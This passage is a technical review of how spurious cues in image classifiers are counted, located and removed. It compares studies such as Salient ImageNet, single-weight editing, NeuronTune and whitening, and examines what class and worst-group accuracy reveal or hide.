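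The closest thing to a count of units that link a cue to a class comes from ImageNet. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, examined the 2,048 final features of a 50-layer ResNet. They used a network trained to resist adversarial attacks, because people can interpret the features of such networks more easily. For each class, they ranked the features by

$$I_{c,k} = w_{c,k}\cdot \text{mean of } \bar a_k \text{ over the training pictures that the network labels } c ,$$

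where $w_{c,k}$ and $\bar a_k$ are the weight and the average activation from the formula for a ResNet's class scores. This is the amount that the feature adds to the class score on average.

Singla and Feizi then showed paid workers the top five features for each of 232 classes. For each feature, the workers saw the five pictures that activated it most, heatmaps of the active regions, and versions of the pictures altered to strengthen the feature. Five workers judged whether each feature showed the main object, a separate object or the background, and Singla and Feizi called it spurious if most of them chose a separate object or the background. Of the 1,160 pairs of a class and a feature, 160 were spurious, and 93 classes had at least one.

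A year later, Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, extended the count to all 1,000 classes:

| Study | Classes examined | Features or components shown per class | Judged spurious | Classes with at least one | Average in those classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singla and Feizi, 2021 | 232 | 5 features | 160 | 93 | 1.7 |
| Singla and colleagues, 2022 | 1,000 | 5 features | 630 | 357 | 1.8 |
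| Neuhaus and colleagues, 2022 | 1,000 | 10 mixtures of features | 322 | 233 | 1.4 |

Most classes with a spurious feature have one or two among their top five, but for 15 classes the workers judged all five to be spurious. The real numbers could be higher, since the workers saw only five of the 2,048 features for each class.

The counts are of class-feature pairs because the same feature can be misleading for one class and essential to another. For example, workers judged a feature that responds to something like mountains to be spurious for "alpine ibex", "ski" and "marmot", but part of the object for "volcano" and "valley". Removing this feature to stop the network from using mountains as a cue for skis would probably make it worse at recognizing volcanoes.

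The workers judged only what a feature shows, so Singla and Feizi separately tested how much the network's answers depend on it. They added noise to the region of a picture that the feature highlights. For the class "drake" (a male duck), noise in the region of any spurious feature lowered the accuracy of a standard ResNet by more than 40 points, while noise in the region of any feature of the duck itself lowered it by less than 5.

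In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) set a stricter standard by counting only harmful cues, meaning those that could on their own make the network predict the class when the object was absent. They also looked for mixtures of features instead of single ones. For each class, they ran principal component analysis on the features' contributions to the class score, which finds the weighted mixtures that vary most between pictures of the class. A person checked the ten most promising mixtures per class, which took about 13 hours for all of ImageNet. A second person reviewed the 337 mixtures judged spurious and kept 322.

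The choice between single features and mixtures matters for the hummingbird class. About 15% of the training pictures of hummingbirds show a bird feeder, and Neuhaus and colleagues found a mixture that responds to feeders. They also examined the five most important single features of the network that Singla and Feizi had used. These features corresponded to very similar groups of pictures, and none picked out the feeder. A search limited to the top single units would therefore have counted no units for this cue, although that network, too, classified pictures of feeders without birds as hummingbirds.

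Neuhaus and colleagues confirmed such shortcuts using real photographs that contain the cue but not the object. Four ImageNet classifiers labelled bird feeders as hummingbirds and graffiti as freight cars, though three of them had not been used to find the cues. Different networks thus tend to learn the same shortcuts from the same training pictures, but the number of units that carry each shortcut can still vary between networks, as it does for whole classes.

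### Editing a single weight

The smallest number is one final-layer weight per class, from Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) in *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*. Changing those weights reduced a classifier's reliance on a spurious cue and raised worst-group accuracy from 75.3% to 93.2% on Waterbirds, from 48.8% to 84.9% on CelebA, and from 62.1% to 78.3% on MetaShift, where the task is to tell cats from dogs against changing backgrounds.

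To find the weight, Hakemi and colleagues copied the network and trained only the copy's last layer, which has about 4,000 parameters, to recognise the cue. For Waterbirds, the copy learned to tell water from land backgrounds with 92.85% accuracy. They then used activations and gradients to score each connection in the copy's last layer, favouring connections that mattered to the cue and as little as possible to anything else. Finally, they took the highest-scoring connection and changed its weight in the original network.

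Hakemi and colleagues don't set this weight to zero. If $\mathbf w$ is the list of weights for a class and $w_j$ is the chosen one, the new value is

$$w'_j = -\,\frac{\lVert \mathbf w\rVert^2 - w_j^2 + 1}{w_j} .$$

They chose this value because it makes the new class boundary perpendicular to the old one while changing only one weight. This is often too drastic, so they use a mix of the new and old weights, $r\,w'_j + (1-r)\,w_j$, where $r$ is the strength of the edit. The best strength was 13% for Waterbirds and 65% for CelebA.

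An edit like this can cancel a cue that many units carry, even though it changes only one weight. Suppose that 40 features respond to water with an activation of 1, and each has a weight of 0.1 in the waterbird score, which has no other weights. Water then adds 4 to the score. The formula changes one of these weights to −13.9 at full strength, or to −3.9 at a strength of 29%. At 29%, the edited feature subtracts 3.9 and the other 39 still add 3.9, so water no longer affects the score.

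The strengths that Hakemi and colleagues report suggest that their edits probably turned the feature into evidence against the class it had supported, which is a stronger intervention than removing it. By their formula, a strength of 13% reverses the sign of any weight smaller than about 0.39, and a strength of 65% does so for any weight smaller than about 1.36. Most weights in a layer with 2,048 weights per class are usually much smaller than that.

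Their experiments on whole classes support the same conclusion. In a small network trained on CIFAR-10, changing a single weight reduced accuracy on any chosen class to almost zero, with little harm to the other classes. A large enough negative weight on a feature that is active for the class can outweigh all the other connections, so this result doesn't show that each class depended on just one.

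The edit does show that at least one final feature follows the cue closely enough to offset it without disturbing the rest of the classifier much. This isn't always possible. In a network trained to tell even digits from odd ones, Hakemi and colleagues could remove the ability to classify each digit except 3. They suspect that 3 shares its features with 8 and has none of its own. The method would probably also fail on a cue that shares all its features with a real property of the class.

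One could test how much of the shortcut depends on the chosen connection by setting its weight to zero and comparing worst-group accuracy with the result of the full edit. If most of the edit's gain remained, the cue would have acted largely through that one feature. If the gain disappeared, the edit must have worked by offsetting what other features contribute.

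## Does a collapsed class show that the network used a shortcut?

A collapse shows that the network needed the removed units to recognise the class, but not that it used a shortcut. Relying on those units is a shortcut if they respond to something that tends to appear with the class but doesn't define it, and the collapse can look the same whether or not that is the case.

### Snow as evidence

One of the four units that mattered most for recognizing ski resorts was labeled "snow". Bau and colleagues conclude that the object detection in their network is "not spurious", because each unit matters to particular classes. They mean that the units affect the network's output as well as responding to concepts such as snow. A unit can do both and still detect a cue that is spurious in the usual sense of merely correlating with the class.

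Whether snow is a shortcut for recognizing ski resorts is debatable. Skiing needs snow, but a resort in July is still a ski resort, and a snowed-in village without lifts isn't one. A network that relies on snow can be acceptable for sorting winter holiday photographs but not for mapping resorts from summer photographs. Ablation can't settle whether snow is a shortcut, because that depends on what we choose the label to mean.

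Snow is clearly a bad cue for telling wolves from huskies. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) trained a classifier on 20 pictures, chosen by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more pictures, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light area at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like. They made the classifier bad on purpose to find out whether people would notice. They first showed participants ten of its predictions, including a wolf without snow and a husky on snow, both mislabelled. More than a third of the participants trusted the classifier, and a little less than half mentioned snow as a possible cue.

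Suppose an experimenter could remove this classifier's snow detector. The classifier would call every animal a husky, and its accuracy on wolves would fall to zero. Someone who saw only that accuracy couldn't tell this collapse from the collapse of the ski resort class.

### Pictures that separate the cue from the class

To test whether the network used a shortcut, an experimenter can use pictures of the class without the cue and pictures of other classes with it. For ski resorts, these could be resorts in summer and snowy villages. Adding the more usual pictures, snowy resorts and villages without snow, makes four groups. The experimenter measures accuracy on each group before and after removing the units.

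In a simplified network, the expected results are easy to work out. Suppose that ski lifts define a ski resort, and that the network answers "ski resort" whenever it detects the evidence it relies on. The table gives its answers before and after the removal:

| What the removed units detect | Ski resorts with snow | Ski resorts without snow | Other scenes with snow | Other scenes without snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
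| Snow, the only evidence in use (shortcut) | right → wrong | wrong → wrong | wrong → right | right → right |
| Snow, but other units detect lifts and either is enough (shortcut) | right → right | right → right | wrong → right | right → right |
| Lifts, the only evidence in use (defining feature) | right → wrong | right → wrong | right → right | right → right |
| Snow and lifts, and either is enough (both) | right → wrong | right → wrong | wrong → right | right → right |

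Most test pictures of ski resorts probably show snow, so ordinary class accuracy mainly reflects the first column of results, where three of the four cases look identical. In the second row, the units carry a shortcut but removing them causes no collapse, so an intact class doesn't rule out a shortcut either.

The first row also shows a limit of using ablation to repair a network. A snow unit is already inactive on pictures without snow, so setting it to zero can't help the network recognise a resort in summer. Accuracy on such pictures can rise only if the removed units were raising the score of a competing class, or if someone retrains the final layer.

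A real network may combine cues in other ways. If it needed both snow and lifts, for example, it would miss resorts in summer but wouldn't mistake snowy villages for resorts. Removing the snow units would make it fail on all resorts. For other scenes with snow, counting how many the network calls "ski resort" is also better than measuring accuracy, because snow units can support several classes. Without those units, a glacier might stop being mistaken for a ski resort but get another wrong label.

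An ordinary test set rarely has enough of the unusual pictures. If five of the 100 ski resorts in the Places365 validation set had no snow, each one would change the accuracy on snowless resorts by 20 points. Waterbirds avoids this problem because its makers chose the backgrounds. Its test set has 642 waterbirds on land and 642 on water, according to Zheng and colleagues.

Bau and colleagues report their main ski resort result as a single balanced accuracy for the whole class. That result is consistent with the first, third and fourth rows of the table.

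### Filters that hurt a face classifier

Researchers who remove units to repair a network have run parts of this test. Ghorbani and Zou trained SqueezeNet on CelebA portraits to tell men from women, and it was much less accurate on Black women. They then recalculated the filters' Shapley values, measuring performance by accuracy on PPB, a set of face photographs in which Black women, Black men, white women and white men are equally represented. A filter with a negative value lowers accuracy on these faces on average.

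Ghorbani and Zou fixed the filters with the most negative Shapley values at their mean output. Accuracy on Black women rose from 54.7% to 81.9%, and average accuracy on PPB rose from 84.9% to 91.7%. Accuracy on white women also improved substantially, while accuracy on CelebA dropped only slightly. Choosing filters by neuron conductance worked less well, reaching an average of 88.7% after 105 filters were removed, far more than the Shapley ranking required.

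The averages imply that accuracy on men fell, which the headline figures don't show. Accuracy on Black women rose by 27.2 points, which accounts for the whole 6.8-point gain in the average of four equally large groups. The other three groups must therefore have averaged about 95% both before and after the repair. Since accuracy on white women rose, the two groups of men must together have lost about as many points.

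We would expect this pattern if the network had become more likely to answer "woman". That shift would raise accuracy on women and lower it on men, even if the network used the same cues as before. Ghorbani and Zou also chose filters by their effect on accuracy, regardless of what the filters responded to, so the improvement doesn't identify a shortcut. It does show that these filters lowered accuracy on PPB. Some of the gain may be specific to those photographs, because Ghorbani and Zou also used accuracy on PPB to rank the filters.

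### Neurons that detect text

A second repair started from a known shortcut. Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, built a training set from ten ImageNet classes with 1,000 pictures each, and wrote the correct class name in the corner of half the pictures. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on it from scratch. In the test set of 100 pictures per class, every picture carried the name of a randomly chosen class, usually the wrong one. The network labelled 58.8% of these pictures correctly, compared with 69.9% of pictures without the misleading text.

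To find the neurons that detect text, they used MILAN, their method for describing neurons in words. It collects the 15 pictures that activate a neuron most and marks the regions where the neuron responds. A captioning model, trained on human descriptions of about 20,000 units, then proposes descriptions $d$ of these regions $E$. MILAN picks the one with the highest value of

$$\log p(d\mid E) - 0.2\,\log p(d).$$

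The first term favours descriptions that fit the regions, and the second penalises phrases that would fit almost any neuron.

Hernandez and colleagues examined 1,024 units, of which 300 had a description containing "text", "word" or "letter". They removed each of these 300 alone and measured the drop in accuracy on validation pictures, which were like the training pictures. They then removed the 300 units cumulatively, starting with the one whose removal had reduced accuracy least.

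Removing 13 neurons raised accuracy on the misleading test set by 4.9 points, a little less than half of the gap to 69.9%. Applying the same procedure to all neurons, regardless of description, raised it by less than 1 point. The descriptions therefore helped find neurons through which the text misled the network.

They chose 13 neurons by checking accuracy on the misleading test set, which wouldn't be available in practice. Using only the validation pictures, they would have stopped at eight neurons and gained 3.1 percentage points, a net 31 more correct answers on 1,000 test pictures.

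The order of removal may also have limited the gain. Half of the validation pictures included the correct class name as text, so neurons that read the text and strongly influenced the answer would have seemed useful and been removed late, although they implement the shortcut most directly. It might have worked better to start with the text neurons that mattered most on pictures with text and least on pictures without it.

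### Dropping final-layer features

NeuronTune, the method of Zheng and colleagues, drops final-layer features that tend to be more active on mislabelled pictures of a class than on correctly labelled ones. It then retrains the final layer with equally many pictures of each class. The table gives the results for 50-layer ResNets, including a control in which they retrained the final layer but dropped no features:

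| | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 72.6% | 97.3% | 47.2% | 95.6% |
| Retrained, no features dropped | 82.7% | – | 53.9% | – |
| Retrained, flagged features dropped | 92.2% | 94.4% | 83.1% | 92.0% |

On Waterbirds, about half of the gain in worst-group accuracy came from retraining with balanced classes. On CelebA, dropping the features accounted for about 29 points of the 36-point gain.

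For landbirds, the features that NeuronTune rates most suspicious mainly respond to water. For waterbirds, the most suspicious features mainly respond to land, and the least suspicious respond to bird parts and also to water. So water counts as good evidence for waterbirds. NeuronTune still drops water features because they mislead the network about landbirds, and it drops a feature for all classes if it is suspicious for any one.

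Zheng and colleagues defend this rule by arguing that, in a well-defined task, a misleading feature for one class can't be a core feature of another. That is reasonable for telling apart two kinds of bird, but less so for ImageNet, where the mountain feature is a misleading cue for skis but part of the object for volcanoes. Their experiments used at most nine classes.

Their theory also suggests that a successful repair need not reduce the weight on the shortcut. They analyse a simple linear model in which a core feature and a cue both predict the label, and the cue is less noisy but sometimes points the wrong way. Training gives the cue a weight of $z$ and the core feature a weight of $1-z$, where

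$$z = \frac{2p-1}{1+r} .$$

Here $p$ is the share of examples in which the cue agrees with the label, and $r$ is the variance of the noise in the cue's relation to the label, divided by the same variance for the core feature. If $p$ is 0.95 and the cue has almost no noise, $z$ is about 0.9. An example with a misleading cue then scores 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, which is clearly wrong.

Under an additional assumption about the features, NeuronTune leaves the weight on the cue at 0.9 but raises the weight on the core feature to about 0.9. The same example now scores about zero. The model relies less on the cue relative to the core feature, but no less in absolute terms.

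### A comparison with whitening

A method can also weaken a shortcut without singling out any units. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) whitened the final features, replacing them with mixtures that are uncorrelated and vary equally, and then trained a new final layer on the result.

They explain its effect by the penalty on large weights that is usual in training such a layer. In the whitened coordinates, the ordinary penalty equals

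$$\tau \sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k},$$

where $v_k$ is the influence of mixture $k$ on the score, $\lambda_k$ is how much that mixture originally varied, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the background changes the features a lot ($\lambda = 100$) and the bird changes them little ($\lambda = 1$), giving the bird the same influence costs 100 times as much. Whitening sets every $\lambda_k$ to 1 and so removes this preference.

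On Waterbirds, whitening alone raised worst-group accuracy 13.5 points above untransformed features and 23.6 points above standardisation, which rescales each feature separately and leaves the correlations in place. Adding whitening to NeuronTune helped much less. On Waterbirds it beat standardisation, but Holstege and colleagues report no such gain over untransformed features. On CelebA the differences in worst-group accuracy weren't significant. On MultiNLI, a text task where the misleading cue is negation, whitening lowered NeuronTune's worst-group accuracy by 0.8 points.

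Holstege and colleagues think that existing methods such as NeuronTune already reduce the classifier's reliance on the directions that vary most, so whitening adds less. If so, NeuronTune's success is weak evidence that the shortcut was in the particular features it dropped, since reweighting mixtures of all the features has a similar effect. On MultiNLI, whitening alone made no significant difference. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation may not be a high-variance cue, and that the network may need it for the task.

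The comparison used a simplified version of NeuronTune, which chose the features once instead of repeatedly, and different validation pictures. Zheng and colleagues used a Waterbirds validation set with 133 waterbirds on land and 133 on water, so misleading backgrounds were as common as typical ones. Holstege and colleagues had 13 on land and 241 on water, and they used only half of the set to find features that mislead the network, which left six or seven waterbirds on land for that search. NeuronTune doesn't need background labels, but it does need enough pictures on which the shortcut fails.

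### Accuracy class by class

Most of these studies don't report accuracy for each class:

| Study | Reported accuracy | By class? |
|---|---|---|
| Ghorbani and Zou, gender | average, and four groups by gender and race | yes for PPB, since each group belongs to one class |
| Hernandez and colleagues, text | average over ten classes | no |
| Zheng and colleagues, NeuronTune | worst group and average; only the average for ImageNet-9 | no |
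| Holstege and colleagues, whitening | worst group, and the average of all groups | no |

Average accuracy can rise while one class collapses. In the text experiment, the 4.9-point gain could mean that every class improved a little, or that nine classes gained 10 points each and the tenth lost 41. The second case is plausible because some text neurons are specific to certain words. One that Hernandez and colleagues illustrate responds to "airline" and "truck". On ImageNet-9, which has nine classes, NeuronTune reached an average of 93.7%. If the classes are equally large, one could have an accuracy of only 43% while the other eight were perfect.

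The problem grows with the number of classes. In another repair, Ghorbani and Zou removed the 16 filters of Inception-v3 that contributed most to adversarial attacks. The success rate of the original attack fell from nearly 100% to 0.1%, and accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 74% to 67%. With 1,000 classes, that loss of accuracy could come from a 7-point drop in every class or from the complete failure of about 95 classes of average accuracy.

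The average can also hide how many new mistakes a repair causes. CelebA's test set has 19,962 pictures, of which only 180 are of blond men, the group on which ordinary classifiers do worst. The figures of Zheng and colleagues imply that NeuronTune corrected between 65 and 95 of these. But average accuracy fell by 3.6 points, or about 720 more mistakes overall, so the network must have got about 800 more of the other pictures wrong. Whether that is acceptable depends on the use, but worst-group accuracy alone doesn't show these added mistakes.

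Worst-group accuracy is a better safeguard against class collapse than the average. If the groups cover every picture of a class, the accuracy of class $c$ is a weighted average of the accuracies of its groups,

$$A_c = \sum_a \pi_{a\mid c}\,A_{c,a} \;\ge\; \min_g A_g ,$$

where $\pi_{a\mid c}$ is the share of the class's pictures with background or attribute $a$. NeuronTune's worst-group accuracy of 92.2% on Waterbirds therefore rules out a collapse of either class on that test set.

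Worst-group accuracy is a weak guarantee when the worst group still does badly. A repair could raise the worst group's accuracy from 47% to 60% while lowering another class's from 95% to 61%, and the reported result would be a 13-point gain. The measure also doesn't cover classes outside the benchmark, which matters if the repaired network has other tasks.

Class accuracy can't replace group accuracy, however. In one comparison, Zheng and colleagues chose each method's settings by the lowest class accuracy on validation pictures instead of the lowest group accuracy. JTT, an earlier method that retrains a network with more weight on the pictures it got wrong, then had a worst-group accuracy of 52.3% on CelebA, compared with 81.1% when its settings were chosen using group labels. Blond men are such a small part of the blond class that its accuracy can be high even if the network fails on most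 of them.

In the same way, accuracy on a large class can hide failure on a smaller class within it. Waterbirds sorts birds from about 200 species into two classes. A species that makes up 5% of the test pictures of waterbirds on land has about 32 pictures. If a repair made the network misclassify all of them but it still labelled 97% of the group's other pictures correctly, accuracy on the group would be 92.2%.
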